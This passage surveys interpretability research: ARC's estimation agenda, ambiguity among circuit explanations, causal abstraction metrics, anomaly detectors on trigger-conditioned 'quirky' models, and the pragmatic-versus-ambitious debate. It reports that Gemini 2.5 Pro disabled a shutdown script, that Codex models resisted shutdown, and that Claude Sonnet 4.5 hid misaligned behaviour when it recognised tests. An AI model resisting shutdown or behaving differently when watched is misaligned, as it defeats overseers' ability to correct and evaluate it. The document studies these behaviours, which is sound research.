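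Trained networks are harder for a different reason. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that its estimation method keeps the lowest-order departures from a Gaussian and drops the rest, whereas training can make particular high-order ones important. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which ones to track and to update this advice at every training step, but it does not yet have a method for doing so.

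### An explanation that nobody has to read

ARC uses "an explanation of a large network" to mean this advice, which an algorithm takes as input to return numbers. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, expect the advice to be a formal object that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person.

In Christiano's example, an explanation of a chess program should let an estimator predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. If the program has learned to play badly on purpose in certain situations, the explanation would include whatever mechanism causes the bad play. The estimator would therefore return a lower chance of winning for those positions, but it would never report that the program "isn't trying".

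ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every network architecture there is a mechanistic estimator that takes a network's weights, an explanation roughly no longer than those weights, and an error tolerance ε. The estimator needs at most about as much time as running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, and its expected squared error is no larger than that of sampling with the same number of inputs.

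This version of the principle is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could just be the answer. Neyman and colleagues therefore give the network an extra input, the context, and require good estimates on average over random contexts. A short explanation can't list the answer for every context, so it has to capture something about how the network works. Another version also requires that the explanation can be found by a process that monitors training and uses about as much computation as training does.

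ARC expects that an estimator that never does worse than sampling would do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs to produce one catastrophe. An estimator that uses the independence of the three conditions can measure the probability of each one separately with a few million runs and multiply the results.

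According to Hilton, the evidence for the principle consists of examples where it seems to hold, a lack of convincing counterexamples, and philosophical argument. The examples are mostly random objects, such as the wide MLPs. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case in which structure has to be identified and passed to the estimator, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

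### Brute facts and real data

The most detailed criticism comes from *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. He argues that some regularities have no deeper explanation. For example, "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", and a method for explaining a language model has to treat that as a brute fact. But it must not treat "the model behaves well when asked to" the same way, because a deceptive mechanism could be producing the good behavior. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which regularities can be left unexplained.

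Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. ARC now expects to explain everything about a purely computational system, including how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. It expects to need brute facts only when data from the outside world is involved, and would then prefer the simplest facts that account for the network's performance. "The model behaves well" would be a poor choice because it is about as complicated as the model itself. The change makes the proposal clearer and easier to test, but nobody has yet tried it on a trained language model.

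Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding these explanations is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

Another difficulty is that every mechanistic estimate starts from a description of the inputs. AlgZoo and the random MLPs use Gaussian inputs. Gabriel Wu's estimate for the largest of K numbers counts only lists without repeated numbers. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, this leaves out 9% of those that Gross and colleagues' proofs cover. Nobody can write down such a description for the text people send to a chatbot. Neyman and colleagues suggest putting a generative model in front of the network to turn random noise into realistic inputs. The estimate then holds for whatever that model produces, but the estimator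 must handle two networks instead of one.

Winer would learn the input distribution from samples and analyze only the network mechanistically, because training may have shaped the network to look good to its developers, whereas natural data has not been shaped to fool anyone. This reasoning is reasonable for photographs or weather records, but less safe for a system whose inputs come largely from other AI models.

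## Small networks with many valid explanations

ARC could account for its 10-parameter network's errors because the network was small enough to check region by region. In networks not much larger, researchers can also list every explanation that passes the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks trained on logic functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found that the tests did not single out one explanation, so the explanations lacked what statisticians call identifiability. Some networks had tens of thousands of explanations that passed.

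### Searching in both directions

The XOR networks have two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. One search, from circuit to algorithm, tests every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output by deleting the rest of the network, and keeps the subsets that still compute XOR perfectly. Then, for each neuron in these circuits, layer by layer, it looks for a threshold that splits the activations into "true" and "false" so that the neuron acts as a logic gate on the neurons before it. Each complete set of gates counts as an interpretation.

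The other search goes from algorithm to circuit. There are 56 ways to write XOR with "and", "or" and "not" at the depth the network allows. For a given formula, the search tests alignments, which assign each intermediate step to a group of neurons, and keeps those with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

In one XOR network, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas and found 159 perfect alignments, with at least one for each.

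The numbers rise quickly with the size of the network. These are medians over many trained networks:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Interpretations (circuit first) | Perfect alignments (algorithm first) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The interpretation counts are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that included more than 70% of the network. Training a network on several logic functions at once lowered the counts, but only up to about four functions.

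Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They made its last few layers small enough to search and found 3,209 working circuits in those layers. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these 3,209.

### Two explanations of one XOR network

The search found 24 interpretations in one circuit of a different XOR network. Two are below, where F1 and F2 are neurons in the first hidden layer and S1 and S2 are neurons in the second.

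| Neuron | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | True unless both inputs are 1 | True only if both inputs are 0 |
| F2 | True only if both inputs are 0 | True unless both inputs are 1 |
| S1 | True if the inputs match | True only if both inputs are 1 |
| S2 | True unless both inputs are 1 | True if the inputs differ |
| Output | Opposite of S1 | Same as S2 |

Both explanations fit because each hidden neuron has three levels of activation, and a true-or-false variable can split them at only one of two places. F1 is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. Explanation A puts the threshold below the middle level, and explanation B puts it above. Describing F1 as a count of the inputs that are 1 would cover both explanations, but the search allowed only logic gates.

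In explanation A the output depends only on S1, and in explanation B it depends only on S2. A single swap could rule out at least one of them. If the base is (0, 1), for which the output is 1, and we give S1 its value from the source (0, 0), the output should change to 0 under A and stay at 1 under B. The circuit-first search doesn't make such swaps and only checks that the gates fit the activations on ordinary inputs.

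The count of 24 also overstates how much the interpretations disagree. They use only six different sets of thresholds, and interpretations with the same thresholds give every neuron the same truth value on every input. Interpretations that share thresholds differ only in what a gate would output for a combination of truth values that never occurs. In explanation A, for example, the output could be "not S1" or "S2 and not S1". These differ only when S1 and S2 are both false, which no input causes.

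The algorithm-first search does use swaps, and it found only 12 alignments in this network, compared with 114,230 interpretations over all the network's circuits. The alignments cover four formulas, but these form two pairs that differ only in which variables they negate. All 12 alignments put "both inputs are 1", or its negation, in the same neuron. They differ in which of two other neurons holds "at least one input is 1", and some add a redundant step in the second layer. Interventions therefore remove most of the ambiguity in this network, and the rest mainly concerns redundant parts. The medians in the earlier table suggest that much more ambiguity remains in larger networks.

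### When the alignment does the computing

Those alignments could only assign variables to neurons. Distributed alignment search also allows rotations of the activations, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires an alignment to stop there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if an alignment can be any reversible map. They prove that every algorithm for a task then has a perfect alignment with every network that performs the task, on five assumptions:

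1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough for the algorithm's steps to fit in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
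5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption sounds strong, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy it, if we ignore rounding.

The proof builds an alignment that works like a lookup table. For example, one hypothesis about the network that adds X, Y and Z is that it first computes P = X + Y. The alignment converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, each of which identifies the input that produced them. P can then be read from its coordinate using a table that lists X + Y for every value of that coordinate.

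When we swap P's coordinate from the source (5, 1, 6) into the base (2, 3, 4), P's coordinate has the source's serial number and the spare coordinate still has the base's. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so we can define the map to convert it back into any activations that aren't already in use. The hypothesis predicts an output of 6 + 4 = 10, so we choose activations for which the later layers output 10. If the hypothesis were P = Y + Z, we would instead choose activations that produce 2 + 7 = 9. Every swap succeeds under both hypotheses, but only because we built the predicted outputs into the map.

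The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a map from a limited number of examples. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps and scored them on swaps not used in training. The first task was deciding whether two pairs of inputs both match or both differ. With rotations as the maps, the model with both equality variables fitted the early layers of a trained network much better than the last hidden layer. With reversible networks, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, and it reached an IIA above 80% even on networks with random weights.

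For one algorithm, however, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. This algorithm copies the first input and computes everything else at the end. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they didn't find the alignment because their maps were too small, since the network seems to retain the first input.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task with Mary and John. The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person introduced. Only the two larger models learn the task. Yet an eight-layer map reached an IIA of essentially 100% on the 410-million-parameter model both before and throughout training. Untrained models of the other sizes also gave perfect scores. No untrained model can do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover these cases, and the result shows that a powerful map can supply the missing computation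 itself.

The dilemma in the title is that restricting alignments to rotations may miss information that a network stores in other ways, while lifting the restriction makes a perfect score uninformative.

### Simple maps and unfamiliar names

Sutter and colleagues' own experiments support two ways of limiting the problem. One is to keep the maps simple. They trained networks to use a particular algorithm, so that they knew the right answer. The task involves three pairs of inputs. If M1, M2 and M3 record whether each pair matches, the network can compute "(M1 and M2) or (M2 and M3)", or the equivalent "M2 and (M1 or M3)". These are approximate IIA scores with rotations, at the layer where training had placed the variables:

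| Algorithm the network was trained to use | IIA for "(M1 and M2) or (M2 and M3)" | IIA for "M2 and (M1 or M3)" |
|---|---|---|
| (M1 and M2) or (M2 and M3) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| M2 and (M1 or M3) | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times. With the more powerful maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both networks. But training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons, which is the easiest case for a rotation and may not happen in ordinary training.

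Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store information non-linearly, including recurrent networks that store sequences this way and language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A rotation, which is linear, can still isolate the plane that contains the circle and swap both dimensions together. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide when a map is too complex.

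The other safeguard is to test the alignment on a different kind of input. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the researchers used entirely different names in the test sentences, the complex map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still worked perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well. A map should carry over to new names if it finds something the network computes for any name, but not if it is only a lookup table for the training names.

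This is the more convincing safeguard because it doesn't require guessing how a network stores information. However, a complex map could still learn a general rule of its own and apply it to new names, so a comparison with the score on an untrained network is still needed.

### What random networks can do

Such comparisons matter for simpler methods too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes running a BERT model with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaging each sentence's activations. Several of the main directions of variation correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

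Even with random weights, a network gives each word its own vector, so the average still reflects which words a sentence contains, and words like "awful" are strong clues to a review's sentiment. The probe's success shows that this information is present, but not that the network learned to represent sentiment.

The paper then compares probes on trained networks with the same probes on 20 randomised copies:

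- For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the random copies.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.
- For the locations of places, the last layers of a Pythia model passed. Here the random copies kept the trained vectors for individual tokens, which already contain some geography.

With only 20 copies, the sentiment result may partly reflect a weak test. The trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers.

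According to the paper, beating a random network is a very low bar. This test guards against reading structure into noise, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network. Explanations A and B of the XOR network could both pass it.

### Agreement on a domain, disagreement outside it

Suppose an explanation uses a simple alignment, beats every random baseline and passes every possible test on its domain. It can still be wrong about the next input. To see why, take two invented networks that add three numbers from 1 to 10:

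G(X, Y, Z) = X + Y + Z

H(X, Y, Z) = X + Y + Z + max(0, X − 10)

H has one extra neuron, which is 0 whenever X is at most 10. The two networks give the same output on all 1,000 inputs in the domain and under all million interchange interventions, because inputs from the domain always set the extra neuron to 0. If "add X and Y, then add Z" is a perfect explanation of G, it is also a perfect explanation of H. But on "11+4+6=", which is outside the domain, G outputs 21 and H outputs 22.

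The same construction works for any network and any limited set of tests. One can add a part that stays inactive in every test and does anything on other inputs. More tests shrink the region where this can happen, but they can't eliminate it unless they cover every input of interest. Extending an explanation beyond its domain therefore requires an assumption in addition to the test results, such as that the network uses the same parts in the same way on the new inputs.

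This limit applies only to what we can infer from tests. We can learn more from the weights, which determine the network's output for every input. Someone who read H's weights would find the extra neuron immediately. Gross and colleagues' proofs can cover inputs that nobody has run because they are based on the weights. In a large network, such a part could be spread over thousands of weights and be much harder to notice.

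Real networks can behave like H without an adversary. One of Weiss and colleagues' automata matched its network on every training and test string but differed from it on some others. *The Dead Salmons* notes that when several explanations fit the data equally well, they can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data, and which one a researcher finds may depend on arbitrary choices in the method. The paper suggests that this is one reason explanations often fail on new data, as the simplified transformers did on new bracket patterns.

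### Living with several explanations

Some researchers would accept having several valid explanations for one network. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. They mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics start from different quantities but predict the same results.

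The comparison suits the pairs of XOR formulas that differ only in which variables they negate, but not explanations A and B, which predict different results for swapping S1. Either explanation is fine for predicting outputs on ordinary inputs, but someone who wants to edit the network needs to know whether to change S1 or S2.

Another common suggestion is to prefer the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and because choosing by simplicity still left more than one explanation in their experiments.

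*The Dead Salmons* proposes that researchers make the purpose explicit by stating which questions the explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation of that form has the smallest error, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore. If the questions are only about XOR's outputs on the four inputs, A and B tie. If they include the swap of S1, at least one of them gets it wrong. Adding questions can therefore settle a dispute, though each one requires more runs of the network. If a tie remains, the researcher can at least report it as uncertainty.

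### When two explanations count as the same

Counting explanations properly requires knowing when two of them are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, swapping "true" and "false" throughout an explanation should not create a new one.

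The paper turns this into a test for two networks that doesn't require anyone to interpret either of them. For each network, it makes variants by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour. It then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network, where resemblance means that a linear map can convert one set into the other. If a and b are the shares of comparisons in which each network's own variant is closer, then

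congruity = 1 − |a + b − 1|

If a and b are both 0.5, a network's own variants are no closer than the other network, and congruity is 1. If both are 0.9, congruity is 0.2. Congruity is also 1 if a is 1 and b is 0, which the formula doesn't distinguish from the case where both are 0.5, so a and b are worth reporting separately.

To check the measure, the researchers wrote six programs that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and built 100 transformers for each. Four programs sort the numbers first, and the other two count to find duplicates. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

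The measure also separated language models by family on the task with Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models share one circuit for this task and GPT-2 models share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the result to a larger one.

But the variants of these language models were made by altering parts outside the published circuits. If those circuits are incomplete, or only one of several that work, some variants may not preserve the computation. High congruity also doesn't identify the shared interpretation, so it can't be used to choose between A and B.

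### Testing the parts an explanation leaves out

An explanation can leave out H's extra neuron or the second neuron for "at least one input is 1" and still pass every swap. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, find that checking such omitted parts is essential. They assembled ten simulated systems, each with an explanation that researchers broadly accept as correct. Some of the systems change over time, and some have continuous rather than discrete variables. For each system they also made invalid explanations by changing either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched.

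They then checked whether more than 30 metrics could tell the valid explanations from the invalid ones. The metrics fell into four families:

- observational metrics, which compare outputs on ordinary inputs
- functional metrics, which compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs
- information-theoretic metrics, which compare what the internal states contain, as probes do
- causal metrics, which compare the effects of interventions

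Only causal metrics were reliable, and only if they also intervened on variables that the explanation leaves out.

IIA doesn't meet this standard because it doesn't test the omitted parts. Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the causal abstraction error. It samples an intervention on the high-level model, picks one of the corresponding low-level interventions, runs both models, and measures the difference between their results. It also intervenes on the omitted variables, which should have no effect on anything the explanation covers. The new metric passed every test on all ten systems, and in some cases about 30 sampled interventions were enough for a stable score.

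The result is good evidence against relying on outputs or probes alone. It is weaker evidence for the new metric, because the researchers designed the metric after seeing which features helped on the same benchmark. They also wrote the alignments by hand, so the benchmark doesn't cover the case in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, where a search for an alignment can build the answers into it.

The result also depends on which values are chosen for the omitted parts. If the values come only from inputs between 1 and 10, H's extra neuron is always 0 and the explanation "add X and Y, then add Z" passes. If larger inputs are allowed, the explanation fails, although it is correct for every sum it was meant to cover. Which result is right depends on whether the claim is about sums of numbers up to 10 or about the whole network.

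## Predicting a language model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs: simplified models against other tools

A simplified model can pass every test on its domain and still be no more useful than a tool that requires less work. For example, a developer who wants to know when to distrust a language model's answer may need only the probability that the model gave to that answer. Researchers have to compare simplified models with such tools on the same task to find out whether the models are worth the extra work.

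Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were right or wrong, both on familiar prompts and on prompts unlike those they had used to build their predictors.

### Five tasks and the tools to beat

Researchers understand some of the five tasks much better than others. In PriceTag, the network decides whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The high-level model has one variable for whether the price is above the lower bound and another for whether it is below the upper bound, and it outputs "yes" if both are true. Two other tasks are completing the sentence about Mary and John and recalling facts about cities. The last two are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, and UnlearnHP, which tests whether the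 network follows an instruction. The high-level model for MMLU covers only the multiple-choice format, not how the network answers questions on algebra or law.

The competing tools don't need a high-level model. A confidence score is the average log-probability that the network assigned to the tokens of its answer. A correctness probe is a linear classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers, and it takes the activations at the last token of the prompt as input.

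Huang and colleagues scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Trying out a variable in other prompts

The main predictor, counterfactual simulation, is based on the assumption that a network that reliably solves a task uses the same steps each time. If the activations on a new prompt clearly encode a variable's value, that value should also work when inserted into the network's activations on other prompts.

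In the task with Mary and John, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose a new prompt introduces Anna and then Peter, and the network answers "Peter", which implies the value "second". The researchers copy the activations at the variable's site from this prompt into prompts that the network answers correctly, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The network should then answer "John" instead of "Mary". If the answer switches as expected in nine prompts out of ten, the answer "Peter" scores 0.9.

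The method can miss an error if the network computed the wrong value but represented it clearly. For this task, the paper also allows the value to be taken from the new prompt instead of the network's answer. Anyone who can read the value off the prompt already knows the right answer, so only the version that uses the network's answer is a real prediction.

The other predictor, value probing, trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the activations at its site. The score is the classifier's confidence, which should be low when the activations fall between two values. Value probing takes less compute than counterfactual simulation, which has to run the network again for every prompt that receives the copied activations. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be hard to collect when a network is usually right.

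### Familiar prompts and changed ones

On familiar prompts, the probe at the last token and confidence scores did about as well as counterfactual simulation. The probe scored 0.955 on PriceTag and 0.940 on UnlearnHP, compared with 0.907 and 0.919 for counterfactual simulation. Confidence scores were slightly ahead on MMLU. Counterfactual simulation led on the other two tasks, scoring 0.999 on Mary and John and 0.924 on cities.

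Huang and colleagues then changed the prompts in ways that left the task the same but made the network less accurate. These are the results for seven of the ten changes:

| Change to the prompts | Network's accuracy | Confidence score | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag: different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mary and John: different language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
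| Cities: different language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Cities: different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU: distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP: longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| UnlearnHP: rephrased prompts | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was best for eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. Value probing was less reliable, and its score fell to 0.61 when the sentences about Mary and John were in a different language.

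The table shows the best version of each method for each row, which nobody could have chosen in advance. The version of the confidence score that reached 0.93 on longer prompts scored only 0.49 on rephrased ones. Counterfactual simulation also depends on such choices. With a different currency, it scored 0.86 when the researchers extracted the answer from the network's text, but 0.62, no better than the confidence score, when they compared the first few tokens.

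Knowing where the network keeps the variable improves even a simple detector. The clearest evidence comes from using the same kind of probe in two places. In PriceTag, the name task and the city task, moving the correctness probe from the last token to the variable's site raised its AUC on changed prompts by 0.11 on average, and by as much as 0.22. It made almost no difference in the other two tasks, where the last token already carries the variable.

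Sites with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) tended to predict correctness better, but some early sites had a high IIA and were still poor predictors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes the quantities at those early sites easily whether or not its final answer is right.

These predictors need the network's activations on each new prompt, so they check answers one at a time. Counterfactual simulation in effect tests whether a prompt lies within the high-level model's domain, as Puyin and colleagues' classifiers did for lists of sentences. It doesn't predict which kinds of prompt will cause problems, whereas Enouen and Galhotra predicted in advance that networks relying less on position would confuse similar labels.

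### Right answers for a different reason

A network can also give the expected answer for an unexpected reason. For example, a network that reports a building is secure when a camera shows closed doors will give the same report if someone puts a photograph of closed doors in front of the camera. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, is meant to catch such cases. It fits an explanation to the network's behaviour on trusted inputs, then flags any new input on which the network reaches its answer in a different way. ARC hopes that its mechanistic estimates will one day make this possible.

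Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a simpler version that replaces the explanation with statistics about activations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice or one of 15 similar names, and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob or a similar name. They trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like prompts among harder questions with names that weren't in the detectors' training data.

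One detector measures how far an activation lies from the average trusted activation, scaled in each direction by how much trusted activations typically vary. A shift of 1 counts as 0.5 in a direction where they typically vary by 2, and as 2 where they vary by 0.5.

The best detectors that learned only from trusted data had an average AUC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Johnston and colleagues don't report error rates at a fixed threshold, but we can estimate them by assuming that normal and anomalous scores both follow bell curves of equal width. A detector that flags 1% of normal inputs would then catch only about 20% of anomalous ones at an AUC of 0.85, and about 9% at 0.76. Also giving the detectors unlabelled test data raised the best averages to 0.94 and 0.79, but an operator wouldn't have such data the first time an anomaly occurred.

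Results also varied by task. The detectors' average AUCs ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 on arithmetic but were close to 0.5 on judging sentiment, even though both networks had learned to treat the two kinds of names differently when judging sentiment.

The detectors may have scored highly partly because they were detecting the names in the prompt rather than how the network found its answer. Detection became harder on most tasks when Johnston and colleagues replaced the original two names with the longer lists. Detectors also did well on modular addition with Mistral, even though it had barely learned to behave differently for Bob.

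Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, raises the more basic objection that a detector has to tell harmful new reasons for a network's behaviour from harmless ones, and unfamiliar inputs will produce plenty of harmless ones. The detector would also treat deceptive reasons as normal if they already explained the network's good behaviour on the trusted inputs.

Counterfactual simulation is closer to Christiano's idea than these detectors are, because it checks for a particular variable instead of for unusual activations in general. Johnston and colleagues didn't test a detector that does this, so their results are evidence against using statistics to find unusual activations more than against Christiano's proposal.

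### The case for simpler tools

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, argues that more interpretability researchers should turn from seeking complete explanations to working on practical safety problems, though some should continue that search as one bet among several. It recommends judging methods on stand-in tasks. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods and building something more complicated only if they fail. These simple methods are prompting, probes, reading the model's written reasoning, and steering, which adds a vector to the activations or subtracts one.

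Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of research on them.

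Google DeepMind similarly found that classifiers built on a few interpretable features generally worked no better than ordinary probes on new kinds of data, although the team had expected them to work better. A study of detecting personal information was a partial exception, but ordinary probes still did better on English text.

Another case needed no access to the network's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. The researchers predicted that a clearer prompt would fix this, and once the prompt said that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. (Some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted in a later study by Palisade Research.)

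This advice rests on the team's view that networks contain some interpretable structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics. Past successes came from the interpretable part, and the team is willing to leave the rest unexplained. It also doubts that complete explanations are possible. For example, networks can compensate for an ablated component, which makes ablation results hard to interpret.

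The Sonnet case is strong evidence that a tool can work without a model of the computation. But the team acknowledges that the vector might itself have contained something related to misalignment and so caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal, though they doubt this. A simplified model of how recognising a test affects Sonnet's choices would be one way to check.

### The reply from those who want full understanding

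*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the original goal. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, compares behavioural experiments to debugging by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, which may mislead. A debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals that several assumptions were wrong at once.

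Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail. A commenter added that training a network against a simple detector pushes the network to hide whatever the detector picks up, and that a full explanation might be harder to evade.

Gao cites OpenAI's work on sparse models as evidence that progress is possible. The GPT-2 circuit for Mary and John has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, while in the sparse models about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The sparse models' circuits also pass a harder test, in which everything outside the circuit is set to its average value over general text instead of over prompts for the task. However, these are new models trained to be readable, and Gao doesn't expect the method to scale to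 the largest models. Gao also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers can devise.

One critic replied that a network contains too much detail to explain completely, and that to be certain of any answer about it, a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in it. Another commenter asked whether one might cover all the relevant data with small regions, each with a valid explanation, and still not explain the whole. Pîslar and colleagues' combined models for adding three numbers already have this form.

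Huang and colleagues' results support part of Gao's argument, since the predictors that held up best on changed prompts relied on quantities the network uses. But these predictors needed only one or a few variables, and they helped even on MMLU, where the high-level model leaves out nearly everything. The results are therefore evidence for partial models, but they don't show that full understanding is necessary. Barez and colleagues list when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems.

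### Comparing methods on shared tasks

The benchmark *MIB* (2025) compares ways of finding circuits and variables in four language models. For circuits, it starts from the margin by which the network prefers the right answer to the answer for a contrasting prompt:

faithfulness = (circuit's margin − margin with everything ablated) / (network's margin − margin with everything ablated)

Suppose the network's margin is 4, and replacing all its activations with those from the contrasting prompt gives −4. A circuit with a margin of 2 then has a faithfulness of 6/8, or 0.75, and one with a margin of 6 has a faithfulness of 10/8, or 1.25. On one of the benchmark's two measures, the circuit with the higher faithfulness scores better. The other measure uses the distance from the network's own faithfulness of 1, which is 0.25 for both circuits. Both measures cover circuits of many sizes.

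The best method overall uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping every connection at once. The circuits it found had an average distance from the network of between 0.00 and 0.22, depending on the model and task, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Measuring the exact effect of swapping each connection separately was sometimes much worse, with a distance of 0.49 for Qwen 2.5 on the Mary and John task. This exact method is so slow that the researchers used fewer examples, and effects measured one at a time may not add up when many connections change together.

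For variables, the benchmark reports IIA. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, including layers that may not carry the variable:

| How the variable's site is chosen | Position of the right option | Country of a city | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77% | 58% | 54% |
| Selected single dimensions | 66% | 53% | 47% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58% | 50% | 38% |
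| Whole vector | 46% | 47% | 35% |

Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it builds its directions to fit the high-level model, whereas the other methods can only select from existing units. But sparse autoencoder features did no better than single dimensions, which need no extra training. *MIB* notes that this agrees with results from AxBench, a steering benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did poorly against simple baselines.

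The low scores for carrying may mean the hypothesis is wrong. The graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 had no step that carries a 1 either.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Adding a non-linear step while training the alignment raised the score for country from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method might learn to compute the variable itself. The simpler of the two new methods left the score for carrying at 53%, which is mild evidence that it was not doing so. In the circuit competition, combining several methods' importance scores worked well. The winning circuits on one measure favoured the right answer far more strongly than the whole network does, so they produce the behaviour well but are less good explanations of it.

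*MIB* compares explanation methods with one another and leaves out prompts that the network gets wrong. A high *MIB* score therefore doesn't show that an explanation would beat a confidence score or a better prompt at a practical task.

### When a detector is enough

A detector is enough when every alarm, whatever its cause, gets the same response, such as having a person check the answer. Its usefulness then depends on how many alarms are false. Suppose a network is right 91% of the time, and a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 72 wrong ones and 182 right ones. That may be acceptable if checking takes little effort, and nobody needs to know how the network arrived at the answers.

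Changing behaviour doesn't always require a readable model either. A steering vector was enough to make Sonnet 4.5 act less as if it were being tested. Narrow edits are harder, because changing the country that a network assigns to Paris without changing the continent requires separating two quantities carried by the same vector. On the city task, replacing the whole vector did no better than intervening at a site with no effect. Distributed alignment search did better because the high-level model specified what to separate. A label alone is not enough for a safe edit, since the attempt to remove German from a language model also damaged its Italian.

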